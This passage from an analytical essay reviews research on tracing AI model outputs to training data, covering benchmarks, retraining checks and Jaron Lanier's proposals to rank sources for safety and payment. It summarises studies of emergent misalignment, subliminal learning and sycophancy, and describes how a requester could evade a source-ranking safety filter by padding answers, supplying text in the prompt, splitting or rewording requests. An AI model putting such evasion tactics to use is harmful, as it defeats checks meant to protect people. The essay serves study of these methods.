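2. For some outputs, leaving out any one cluster changes nothing, or almost nothing.
3. So no single cluster is responsible for those outputs.

To test the second premise, Dai and Gifford built image models from separately trained parts and averaged the parts' predictions. In a model with four parts, one artist's work might go only into parts 1 and 2, and another's only into parts 1 and 3. Deleting parts 1 and 2 removes all influence of the first artist's work but leaves the second's in part 3. They regenerated each picture from the same random noise after each possible omission and recorded the largest change.

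They did this for 24 such models, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images. The largest change that any omission caused shrank as the number of training images grew, even when each omission covered everything by one artist or every picture of one person. In one case, the closest match to a generated image was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work hardly altered the image. The decline also appeared when they retrained small models from scratch, and when every omission removed the same proportion of the data.

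This is good evidence that the largest change shrinks, but weaker evidence that it disappears. Dai and Gifford found that only 14 of 3,731 images stayed the same whatever was omitted. These were pure black-and-white pictures of digits, in which a small change in the model's predictions may not alter any pixel. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), an earlier version of the research, extrapolated the trend to 100 million images, about 600 times as many as in the later study's largest dataset, and predicted imperceptible changes. An omission can also make an output less probable without changing it.

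The first premise is more doubtful, because it is the test that fails in cases of overdetermination. It implies that neither B nor C is responsible for the bridge date, although the model could only have learned the date from them. Dai and Gifford themselves suspect that omissions have so little effect because the training data repeat the same features many times. If so, their unattributable images are overdetermined, and some clusters may be responsible for them even though no single cluster was necessary.

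Dai defends the premise in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), a news article about the research, by saying that data whose removal changes nothing "didn't affect the output". A defender could add that the NESS test is too generous. If a million cat photographs could each have taught a model to draw a cat, the test counts all million as causes, which is of little use to someone looking for a source. A Shapley value would give each photograph a millionth of the credit, which is hardly different from none. But with only two interchangeable reference works, the difference between some credit and none matters a lot, and it is wrong to conclude that neither affected the output.

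Another reply is that the clusters are too small. Removing B and C together lowers the score by 6, so the pair is responsible even by the first premise. Dai and Gifford accept that larger groups may be attributable, and note that the whole training set trivially is. Their results suggest the groups would have to be larger than one artist's work. When they held the proportion of omitted data constant, they divided the images into 96 random groups, which scattered similar images. Grouping similar images together might have preserved much larger effects.

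According to MIT's article, it is an open question whether the same decline occurs in language models. Dai and Gifford think it probably does, because the redundancy is in the data rather than in the type of model. That is plausible for a common phrase or a familiar style, but a date that appears in only one document has no substitute, however large the rest of the training set is.

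## How far the estimates can be trusted

Any rule for sharing credit depends on how the response score changes with the training data, and developers of large models can only estimate those changes. Researchers mainly test these estimates by removing the data that a method ranks highest and retraining the model, by planting data whose effect they already know, or by comparing the rankings from different methods.

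### Removing the top-ranked data

In a removal test, researchers rank the training documents by estimated influence on a response, delete the top-ranked ones, train a new model with the same settings and measure how far the response score falls. If the score falls further than it does after deleting the same number of random documents, the deleted set included something that affected the response. But some of the deleted documents may have had no effect, and influential ones may remain in the training data.

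Like the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a removal test can favour a method that gets the effects of single clusters wrong. In the bridge example, a method with the correct removal effects ranks A first and the other three clusters equal, so it might delete A and B, which lowers the score by 2. A method that wrongly gives reference works B and C large individual effects would delete both and lower the score by 6.

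Researchers can also choose what to delete before they calculate any scores, which tests the middle and bottom of a ranking as well as the top. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a test on GPT-2 small, using 50 training examples picked at random. For each of 50 seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 more, each with one of those examples removed from its training data, for a total of 2,550 models.

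### Planting data with a known effect

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* includes a benchmark of invented facts, for which the researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model. Some facts were functions that always return the same value, and others were rules for sorting objects. Each fact appeared in N differently worded documents, and a method's score was the share of those documents that it ranked in its top N.

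With one document per function, *TRAK* scored about 0.9 and EK-FAC scored 0.70. With 50 documents per function, *TRAK* fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC fell to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions lowered *TRAK*'s score to nearly zero. Keyword search did well in every setting because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the right documents.

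The researchers traced part of the problem to the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to a token, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log[p / (1 − p)]

The loss on the left is the usual one, and the loss on the right is the negative log-odds. If the model gives the date in B's entry a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient for that token is only 1 per cent as large as the log-odds gradient. For a token with a probability of 0.2, it is 80 per cent as large. The date therefore contributes almost nothing to the calculation, because the model has learned it so well. The researchers switched to the log-odds gradient and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For one simple gradient method, in a setting with 50 documents per function and irrelevant lookalikes, these two changes raised the score from 0.01 to 1.00.

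The new log-odds gradient also helped in a removal test on an existing set of facts. Deleting the documents that *TRAK* ranked highest lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 8 per cent with the old gradient and by 40 per cent with the new one. For EK-FAC, the two changes together raised the drop from 30 to 46 per cent.

The benchmark doesn't test whether a method estimates removal effects, though. Because 50 documents that teach the same fact are redundant, even exact removal effects might not rank them above unrelated ones. The low scores may therefore partly reflect accurate estimates of removal effects. A method that does well on the benchmark can find the whole group that taught a fact, like B and C together, but its scores don't show what would happen if one member were missing.

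Planted causes may also be easier to find than natural ones. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, chose to plant a concentrated cause, citing research by Blank and colleagues on sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Blank and colleagues found that the habit was spread so widely through the training data that filtering it out meant losing much of the data.

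### Checking whether methods agree

Comparing methods with each other takes much less computation than retraining. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings or shared words in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets each and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 documents per model and dataset.

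The rankings of gradient methods and embedding methods had almost no correlation. Schoenegger and Roth also checwhether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a test on which guessing is right 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only for pairs of methods that used the same kind of information. For pairs that used different kinds, it exceeded 65 per cent only between shared words and embeddings. The patterns varied little between models.

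Schoenegger and Roth conclude that two methods can have a low correlation over the full ranking and still agree on which of two documents matters more. This is doubtful because their test fits a separate weight, which can be negative, for each test example. A method that ranks every document in the reverse order of another would therefore count as a perfect predictor of it. Influence functions and simpler gradient methods predicted each other well but had an average correlation near zero. The most likely explanation is that their rankings agree for some test examples and are reversed for others. An auditor could not swap one method for the other, because a reversed ranking would make the most helpful cluster look like the most harmful.

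If two methods are meant to estimate the same effect and their results differ, at least one is wrong. Matching results don't prove that either is right, because both methods may share a faulty assumption. For example, an influence function and MAGIC can both estimate that reference works B and C jointly contributed nothing. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

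### Right order, wrong sizes

Many tests, including the LDS, check only whether a method puts things in the right order. Suppose three clusters have true effects of 6, 2 and 0.1, and a method estimates 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28. The rank correlation is perfect, but a company that paid in proportion to the estimates would give each cluster about a third of the money, instead of 74, 25 and 1 per cent.

Scores based on cosine similarity, such as TrackStar's, often rank training data well, but by design they don't measure the size of an effect. To check effect sizes, researchers have to compare the predicted change in the output's score with the actual change, in the same units.

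### Attribution methods against simpler ones

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around three practical tasks. The first is to select data that will improve a model. The second is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless data include safe replies to similar prompts, such as refusals. The third is to find the training texts behind a fact. The researchers replaced names in those texts with false ones, for example Microsoft with Google, so that matching keywords would not be enough.

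The tests covered gradient methods such as EK-FAC, Grad-Sim (the cosine similarity of two gradients) and LESS, along with MATES, which trains a small model to predict influence. The methods they were compared with included keyword search, Rep-Sim (the similarity of the model's internal states) and ready-made classifiers. The table gives the best result of each type.

| Task | Best attribution method | Best competitor | Random choice |
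|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing pretraining data, 1B model (average accuracy) | 50.3 (Grad-Sim) | 50.6 (a classifier for educational value) | 49.8 |
| Choosing fine-tuning data for MMLU, 8B model (accuracy) | 60.0 (LESS) | 62.4 (RDS+, a variant of Rep-Sim) | 60.2 |
| Finding unsafe examples, 8B model (1 is perfect) | 0.63 (LESS) | 0.99 (Rep-Sim) | – |
| The same, with similar safe examples | 0.44 (Grad-Sim) | 0.82 (WildGuard, a safety classifier) | – |
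| Finding texts behind a fact, 8B model (share found in the top 50) | 0.626 (Grad-Sim) | 0.625 (Rep-Sim) | – |

The pretraining results come from the later of two checkpoints. At the earlier one, MATES beat the classifier by a negligible 0.03 points. Grad-Sim took 11 times as much computation as random selection. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, three random selections scored between 59.4 and 60.9, so LESS did no better than random selection.

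Attribution did best at tracing facts, where keyword search found only 31 per cent of the texts for the 8-billion-parameter model. But Rep-Sim tied with Grad-Sim on the largest model and found more texts than three of the five gradient methods on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, so Jiao and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that attribution consistently beats its competitors on this task.

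These results are a reason to try a simple method before a computationally demanding one, but they are only indirect evidence about the effects of removing data. A classifier can recognise an unsafe text even if that text did not change the model. Data selection also concerns future training, and Matlin and colleagues point out that the examples that have influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. Jiao and colleagues did run some retraining checks, in which removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe made the retrained model safer, and removing the texts that attribution methods had found changed the model's factual predictions.

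### Testing estimates while a model learns a skill

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC, which calculates influence by working backwards through every training step. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families: worked examples, single sums, procedures in words, and computer code. The models trained on problems that require multiplying and then adding, and were tested on 200 problems that require adding and then multiplying.

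The method failed over a full training run of 30,518 steps. The quantity it carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent at each step. Even at 0.4 per cent, this multiplies a number by about 10⁵³ over the full run, and 45 per cent of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Capping the growth kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, close to chance.

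The estimates were much better over short stretches of training. The researchers took four checkpoints of the larger model, ranging from before it could solve any test problems to when it could solve most. For each one, they calculated scores for the next 100 steps, then removed random sets of data and repeated those steps. The LDS was at least 0.99 for three of the stretches and at least 0.86 for the fourth. With the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 when the stretch was lengthened to 400 steps, though the batches were also smaller. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that errors build up with the number of steps.

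Scores for individual blocks of text didn't carry over between runs. When the researchers changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the correlation between old and new scores was never above 0.09. Patterns at the level of families were consistent, with worked examples and single sums supplying far more of the most helpful and most harmful blocks in each run than their share of the data would predict. An auditor who wants a result that holds for more than one training run should therefore prefer clusters to single documents.

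Lee and colleagues also removed whole families. They started from a checkpoint at which the larger model solved 17 of the 200 problems and trained it further, leaving out one family at a time and using three seeds.

| Removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random data | 148 |
| Procedures in words | 144 |
| Computer code | 139 |
| Single sums | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

The order matched the order in which the families supplied extreme scores. With four families, a perfect match would happen by luck 1 time in 24.

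The usual way to estimate a cluster's effect is to add up its members' scores, which here would have badly underestimated the effect of the worked examples. They included both strongly helpful and strongly harmful blocks, and their average score was close to zero, but the model learned nothing without them. The comparison isn't exact, because the scores covered 100 steps and the removal covered eight passes over the data. The worked examples also had the same format as the test, so part of their effect may come from teaching the model how to lay out an answer.

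### The largest checks by retraining

The largest published check of estimated effects by retraining appears to be the one by Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*. They used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but only 20,000 fine-tuning examples for each. Their method trains several slightly altered copies of a model and measures whether a training example's loss and the response's loss rise and fall together across the copies:

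score = Σ_k (a_k − ā)(b_k − b̄) / (K − 1)

Here a_k is the loss on the training example under copy k, b_k is the loss on the response, ā and b̄ are their averages, and K is the number of copies. In the language-model tests, the researchers divided this by the spread of each loss to get a correlation.

The researchers removed up to 3,000 maths examples or 17,500 instructions, starting with the top-ranked ones, and fine-tuned the model again. Test accuracy generally fell further than when they removed examples selected using LoGra, a fast gradient method, though LoGra did slightly better in the smallest removal of instructions. They deleted the clusters ranked highest by their estimates, not groups defined in advance, and measured average accuracy instead of the effect on a single response.

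The largest check on predefined clusters of pretraining data seems to be by Lee and colleagues, who removed families from the data for a 152-million-parameter model, with a training run of 3 billion tokens. They continued from a checkpoint instead of retraining from the beginning. Isonuma and Titov did retrain a 125-million-parameter model from the beginning, leaving out each of eight datasets in turn. Khaddaj and colleagues checked predictions on 760-million-parameter models, but they replaced the whole dataset instead of removing a cluster. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues retrained a 2.8-billion-parameter model without certain texts, but they weren't testing influence estimates.

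The largest OLMo model trained on about 1,500 times as many tokens as Lee and colleagues' model, and nobody has publicly shown that estimates for a removed cluster stay accurate across that difference in scale. AI companies may have run larger checks without publishing them.

### Several stages of training

A deployed chatbot goes through pretraining on a large corpus, fine-tuning on example conversations, and usually reinforcement learning (RL). An ordinary influence function treats all of this as one stage. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* links two stages. It treats fine-tuning as a search for parameters that lower the fine-tuning loss, with a penalty α/2 · ‖θ_ft − θ_pt‖² for moving away from the pretrained parameters. Up to a constant factor, the influence of a pretraining document z is then

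∇v · (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ · H_pt⁻¹ · g_z

The last two terms give the shift that removing z would cause in the pretrained parameters. The term before them estimates how much of this shift remains after fine-tuning. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature h, the remaining share is α/(h + α). With α = 1, the whole shift remains where h is 0, and a tenth of it remains where h is 9.

This method beat the one-stage version on a fact-tracing benchmark, and the researchers also applied it to a chatbot with 3 billion parameters. Fact tracing tests whether a method finds the right documents, so the effect of removing those documents remains uncertain. The researchers also added the penalty afterwards for the calculation, and actual fine-tuning may not behave as if the penalty were there.

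Pretraining can also change how much a model learns from later training. Lee and colleagues pretrained one small model on code and another on web text, neither of which contained any arithmetic, and then gave both the same 800 steps of maths training. The model pretrained on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the other solved 26. Within the maths phase, the estimates agreed almost perfectly with the results of retraining. But scores for that phase can't measure the effect of the earlier code, which was apparently large.

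RL also complicates the estimates because the model generates its own training texts. It produces several answers to a prompt, called rollouts. A program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Removing a pretraining cluster would change the rollouts, and therefore what the model learns from RL.

Nautiyal tested whether gradient methods could find the rollouts behind a planted habit. A short round of fine-tuning first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to associate the invented word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Early in RL, a program then gave a bonus to some rollouts that contained "QZXBT". These rewarded rollouts were a real cause of the habit. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded rollouts had made the habit 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing random rollouts had no effect.

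The gradient methods seemed to find it, with a precision of about 0.4 when chance was about 0.09. But ranking by gradient size alone, ignoring the habit, did about as well. In this form of RL, a group of rollouts with identical scores causes no update, and the bonus made the scores differ. A large gradient was therefore mainly a sign that training had happened at that step. When Nautiyal compared individual rollouts and controlled for fluency, the results changed with the seed. For one model, they changed even with a new sample of rollouts, from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. But the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone pointed in a consistent direction across all three seeds, which suggests that scoring single tokens may work better.

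*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) reports that filtering rollouts with approximate attribution improves RL, but a filter can help training without identifying what caused a particular behaviour.

### Text written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Suppose a model learns the bridge's opening date from reference work B and writes an article about the bridge, and a second model trains on the article but not on B. For the second model, the article has a removal effect of 6 and B has none, because B isn't in its training data. To measure what B contributed, someone would have to retrain the first model without B, have it write a new article, and retrain the second model with that article in place of the original.

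Identifying which model wrote a text is a more modest goal than tracing the text to training data. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tried this with generated passages about financial risk. Identification was 98.7 per cent accurate on the original passages, 53.1 per cent after paraphrasing and 29.0 per cent after a change of style. Generated passages could still be distinguished almost perfectly from the human texts in the test. An auditor might therefore be able to tell that a model wrote a document but not which model, let alone which training data influenced it.

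Other researchers start from the trained model and try to identify the model that taught it. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that closely related teachers are hard to tell apart, and that later fine-tuning can make an earlier teacher impossible to identify with the methods tested. Failing to detect a teacher therefore doesn't prove that the developer didn't use it.

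Keeping records from the start is the more reliable solution. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026), which deals with synthetic speech, argues that losing the history of how an item was generated makes the history of its effect on a model ambiguous. Its audit still found gaps in the upstream records. A complete record would give an auditor the right clusters to test, but the auditor would still have to estimate their effects.

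### Outsiders without the corpus or the weights

Most people who want to know where a response came from don't work for the company that trained the model. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines what these outsiders can do. Some know the general type of network, some can send the model questions, some can do both, and some can do neither. Others know the full design but can't afford to train the model. An outsider's main option is to train a substitute model on the same data and calculate scores from that.

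Substitute models gave useful scores when they were the same type of network as the target, even if their sizes differed. Substitutes of a different type failed, even when trained to imitate the target's answers. An outsider who can only send questions to a commercial model would therefore have difficulty getting useful scores.

Untrained networks also gave better-than-chance scores. Using them saves a lot of computation, but the result suggests that these tests partly measure similarity between texts, since an untrained network hasn't learned anything from the texts. Zhang and colleagues add that the LDS can't show whether scores are right for one particular trained model, such as a deployed chatbot.

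All of these experiments assume that the outsider has the training data. Zhang and colleagues point to laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data. But a summary doesn't include the documents needed to calculate gradients or train a substitute model. Someone with only a few candidate documents can use membership inference to try to find out whether the model was trained on them, but this doesn't show how much they contributed to its output.

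Pan and colleagues applied a version of their method to OpenAI's GPT models without access to the weights, and believe this was the first data attribution for a proprietary language model. The quantitative tests of this version used small photographs, but the GPT results were individual case studies. The method also needs a list of candidate documents, so it can't find a source the user doesn't already have.

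### Answers that use search or long reasoning

If a chatbot searches the web before it answers, the bridge's date may come from a page it retrieved. Removing B and C from the training data would then hardly change the answer, and their low removal effect would be correct. An auditor also has to decide whether to give the retrained model the same pages or let it search again. Reusing the pages measures how the training data affected the model's use of them, while a new search also includes the effect on what the model searches for. None of the tests described above let the model search.

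Long reasoning raises a similar problem. Many models write out intermediate steps before the final answer. If those steps already contain the date and the auditor keeps them fixed, the final answer stays likely even in a model that never saw B or C. The missing influence is in the probability of the steps. For the overall effect on the answer, the auditor would have to average over the different steps that each model might write:

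p(answer) = Σ_s p(s) · p(answer given s)

Here s is one possible chain of steps. There are far too many chains to list, so the auditor would need to sample them, which adds noise.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tested only single-token answers and leaves longer answers and multi-step reasoning to later research. Pan and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing these, because their maths data contained step-by-step solutions, but they measured how many problems the model solved, not where any one solution came from. The arithmetic problems in *MathaMAGICal* also had intermediate steps, but only two each.

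### What researchers have recovered so far

| Subject | What tests have shown | What they haven't shown |
|---|---|---|
| Planted facts | Adjusted gradient methods can find nearly all the documents that teach an invented function | That this works for facts in an ordinary pretraining corpus |
| Fine-tuning data | Removing top-ranked examples can lower the accuracy of models with up to 8 billion parameters | That the estimated size of each cluster's effect is right |
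| Broad kinds of pretraining data | Scores from a short stretch of training put four families of arithmetic data in the right order | The effect of one publisher's archive on one response of a large model |
| Pretraining as a whole | Estimates over about 100 steps can match retraining closely | That estimates over a full run do so |
| Reinforcement learning | Gradients can identify the steps at which training happened | That they reliably identify the rollouts behind a habit |
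| Model-written text | A classifier can often name the model that wrote an unaltered passage | Which documents that model had learned the content from |
| Outside access | Substitute models of the right type give useful scores if the outsider has the training data | Reliable attribution to an undisclosed corpus |
| Search and long reasoning | Removing top-ranked maths examples lowers average accuracy on problems that need several steps | How much a training cluster contributed to one long chain of reasoning, or to an answer that used search |

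## What a ranking of clusters can show about an output

On Inner Cosmos, Lanier gave two reasons for wanting chatbots to list their main sources. One is safety, and the other is payment.

His safety example is someone who wants a model to explain how to make a bomb from things in the kitchen. This person disguises the request, perhaps as a question about a cake recipe that indirectly refers to a film with a bomb in it. Lanier would look at the source documents that mattered most to the answer. If one of them has a bomb in it, "you've nailed it". He calls this an "x ray into intent" and says that there isn't really any substitute for it. The argument has four premises:

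1. Harmful answers depend on training data that people can recognise as harmful.
2. The estimate ranks those data near the top.
3. The ranking is ready before the user sees the answer.
4. The requester can't hide the sources by disguising the request.

It also assumes that harmless answers have different sources.

### Information and willingness

To give harmful instructions, a model needs both the information and a tendency to share it, and these can come from very different training data.

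The first premise is plausible for information. If developers keep texts on a dangerous subject out of the training data, the model can't learn from them. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) cites research by O'Brien and colleagues as evidence that such filtering resists later attempts to restore the behaviour by fine-tuning. But a capable model might still work out a dangerous procedure from ordinary chemistry and engineering texts that nobody would label as being about bombs.

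A model's willingness to give harmful answers is harder to trace. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this from a jailbreak, in which someone uses a prompt to trick a model into breaking its rules, because a misaligned model may still refuse directly harmful requests. The effect disappeared when the researchers told the model that the insecure code was for educational purposes, so the code alone doesn't explain it.

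In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used attribution to look for the training examples responsible for misaligned answers. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, then asked it 44 questions, ten times each, on subjects such as politics, relationships and medical emergencies. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 9, and anything below 3 counted as misaligned. Fewer than 5 per cent of answers were misaligned before the fine-tuning, and about 45 per cent were afterwards. The researchers then tried different ways of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove, and repeated the fine-tuning 12 times for each.

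| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The fifth with the most estimated influence | about 40% |
| The fifth with the least estimated influence | almost 55% |
| The fifth that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated least harmful | about 47% |

Attribution revealed real differences between examples that all contained bad advice. But removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate of misaligned answers by only 5 points, probably because the remaining examples taught much the same thing. In a piece for USC Annenberg, Lanier suggests finding ways to "turn off the influence of data" from malicious or useless sources. Here that would mean removing nearly the whole dataset, since a model trained on only the least influential 5 per cent still gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time.

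Nobody has fully explained why some examples matter more. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to rank higher, but choosing examples by these qualities changed the model less than choosing them by influence. The rankings also varied between models. Correlations were 0.75 to 0.85 between seeds of the same model. Between different models, they were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for a dataset of automotive advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice.

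*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) partly explains how the misalignment spreads. Fine-tuning shifted the model's internal states in similar directions for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions. Training on career advice can therefore cause a dangerous answer about a medical emergency, but an auditor who saw career advice at the top of the list might dismiss it as a mistake.

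### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, the data responsible for a behavior don't look harmful. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on those numbers. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, although the data contained no mention of the animal. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. As the 2026 paper's title indicates, the effect may depend on LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

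Weckbecker and colleagues tested whether attribution could find the numbers responsible, using three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and three animals for each model. They ranked the data with gradient methods, trained students on different parts of the ranking, and asked each student 200 times for its favourite animal.

EK-FAC worked well for a preference for dogs in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, where either the top 30 per cent of number lists or the top 10 per cent of individual tokens reproduced the full effect. The ranking was much less informative for a preference for elephants. For OLMo 3 7B, ranking whole lists was almost useless except for the dog preference. The researchers found no consistent explanation for these differences.

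The strongest signal usually came from divergence tokens, the points where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. Finding these tokens requires access to those other teachers, which an auditor who doesn't know which trait to look for is unlikely to have.

The first premise therefore fails for traits like these, because nobody would recognise a list of numbers as being about dogs. But bomb instructions contain far more detail than a preference for an animal, and these experiments don't show that number lists can pass on anything so complex. Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning are mainly evidence against the premise as it applies to a model's willingness to do harm.

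### What ranks high for one answer

Lanier wants a list of sources for each answer, but the experiments on bad advice and number lists measured behaviour over many answers. *Concept Influence* (2026) gives an example of a ranking for a single answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of normal and misaligned opinions, then asked it how to get revenge on someone. It recommended buying a weapon on the black market, with asides about identity checks, privacy and free speech.

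The researchers grouped the training examples using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal state into features that often have a recognisable meaning. Influence functions gave the highest scores to clusters about legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. None of these topics involves violence, so Lanier's x-ray would have missed it.

Kowal and colleagues' own method did better. It replaces the response score with the strength of a chosen direction in the model's internal state, here one associated with evil. The top clusters then concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all of their influence came from the misaligned opinions. Removing data by this ranking also reduced the evil trait more than using the standard ranking did. But someone has to choose the direction beforehand, so the method works better for investigating a known problem than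 for discovering an unexpected one.

Redundancy can also keep harmful data off the list. Two manuals with the same instructions would both score 0, like reference works B and C. The developer would solve this by putting all texts about explosives into one cluster, but would have to think of that cluster in advance.

### Getting the ranking in time

Kowal and colleagues took 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 training examples with influence functions, not counting the time spent preparing the inverse Hessian. At that rate, scoring the 3.2 billion documents used to train the largest OLMo model would take about 118 years on the same hardware. Their fastest alternative, which compares each example's internal state with a chosen direction, took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples and would take nearly six years for the whole collection.

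The third premise is much more plausible if the developer fixes the clusters in advance and stores only their total gradients. Comparing an answer with these totals might take seconds, though the result would have the usual errors of influence functions. The chatbot would also have to delay its answer until the check was complete.

### Hiding the sources

The revenge example suggests that a requester could evade the check by asking for a long answer that is mostly about tax law, with the dangerous part in one paragraph. Clusters about tax law would then dominate the ranking. Scoring each paragraph separately would help prevent this.

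Other tricks are harder to stop. A requester could put most of the dangerous text in the prompt and ask the model to correct it. The prompt would then make much of the answer likely regardless of what the model had learned about bombs, so the bomb cluster would have a smaller effect. The requester could also split the task into harmless-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. Rewording can also make a source search fail, as the indirect questions in *DataDignity* did, although that test measured factual support, not influence.

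Showing users the list would make the safety check easier to evade, because they could keep rewording a request until the bomb documents disappeared. If the documents appeared, the requester could use the list to find the instructions. A safety check of this kind therefore has to be secret, which conflicts with Lanier's wish to show people where answers come from.

### The same chemistry for different purposes

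A ranking of clusters shows which training data made a text more likely, but not whether the text is harmful. Even if all four premises hold and a cluster about explosives ranks first, the text might be a safety leaflet, since the same chemistry can help someone prevent an explosion or cause one. It might also be a history of mining, or a refusal, since a model may well learn to refuse bomb requests from training examples about bombs.

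When dangerous requests are rare, most of the answers flagged by a check on cluster rankings can be harmless. Suppose, hypothetically, that one request in 100,000 is for bomb instructions, and that the check flags an answer whenever the explosives cluster ranks first. If that happens for 90 per cent of these requests and one in 1,000 of the others, fewer than one in 100 flagged answers would be dangerous.

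Reading the answer is usually a better safety check than ranking the clusters behind it. If the answer contains bomb instructions, a safety classifier can look for them directly, without any information about the training data. The ranking would help when an answer uses code words that the classifier misses but the ranking picks up. Existential Hope's *The best AI future nobody is talking about*, the notes to a 2026 podcast with Lanier, mentions an approach to AI safety inspired by multi-factor authentication, where a login needs more than one proof of identity. A ranking of sources could be one of several checks in such a system, but it would be useful only if it caught answers that the others missed.

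Attribution is more promising for investigating failures than for deciding which answers to block. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggested using it to trace safety failures to particular training data. An investigator has time to try several groupings and test the results by retraining, and a false lead wastes some work but doesn't block a harmless answer.

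### Paying people for their influence

Lanier also wants sources listed so that AI companies could pay the people behind them. His example is Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*. When people praise Data's violin playing, he credits the three hundred violinists whose playing he combined, and Lanier likes that Data knows exactly who they are.

Lanier wants payment to encourage people to produce better data. He fears that otherwise everyone will live on a universal basic income and feel useless. He told Existential Hope that there could be "new classes of creative people instead of new classes of obsolete people". In his 2023 *New Yorker* essay, quoted in *Jaron Lanier--There is no AI*, he imagines technology companies making money too, by charging fees for connecting contributors with users.

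Eagleman objected that every poet draws on a whole culture. Lanier replied that technology, unlike science, has to serve someone, and that technologists who give people no special status can't say whom their work is for. Copyright law can deal with the worst cases of one author copying another. Lanier accepts that the result is "rough justice".

This is a good reason to make AI serve people, but a weaker one for paying them according to influence, since a basic income would serve people too. Lanier's argument about incentives is stronger, but it works only if influence measures usefulness, which it often doesn't. Under a simple scheme, the most influential pieces of bad career advice would earn the most. If a chatbot repeated a myth about the bridge, the website that spread the myth would get paid. A better scheme would pay only for good answers, but then someone would have to decide which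 answers are good.

### Tiny shares

Lanier concedes that many payments would be worth less than a nickel. Suppose a company earns one cent from an answer and gives half to contributors. A cluster with 1 per cent of the influence would earn a dollar after 20,000 such answers, and its owner might have to share that dollar with thousands of authors.

Working out the shares could cost more than the payments themselves. If the hardware in Kowal and colleagues' timing test cost $2 an hour, scoring 1,000 examples to divide a payment of half a cent would cost about 65 cents. A company could avoid this by estimating influence for a small random sample of answers and dividing its total payments accordingly. That would also average out some of the noise, but contributors would no longer know which answers they were being paid for.

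Lanier replies that he is thinking of people who supply something new, perhaps for industries that don't exist yet, rather than of small payments for a shoe or a cat picture. He expects the best of these people to get rich. That is possible, since an irreplaceable source has a stronger claim to payment. But to earn much, new work also has to affect answers that many people want, so a brilliant study of an obscure subject might earn almost nothing.

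### Gaming the score

Contributors can sometimes raise their share by copying data or splitting it under several names. They could also train a model on someone else's work and sell its output as their own. Wührl and colleagues argue that text written by models should still carry obligations to the original authors, because people would otherwise have an incentive to launder data this way. To discourage copying, they suggest crediting the oldest matching source. But an influence estimate doesn't show which source came first, so the company would need reliable publication dates.

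Even honest contributors might start writing to raise their scores. Influence estimates can depend on details such as word order, so an author might rewrite every sentence to match the questions people ask most. Lanier wants people to stop chasing virality online, but paying them by score could lead them to chase scores instead.

### Choosing what to pay for

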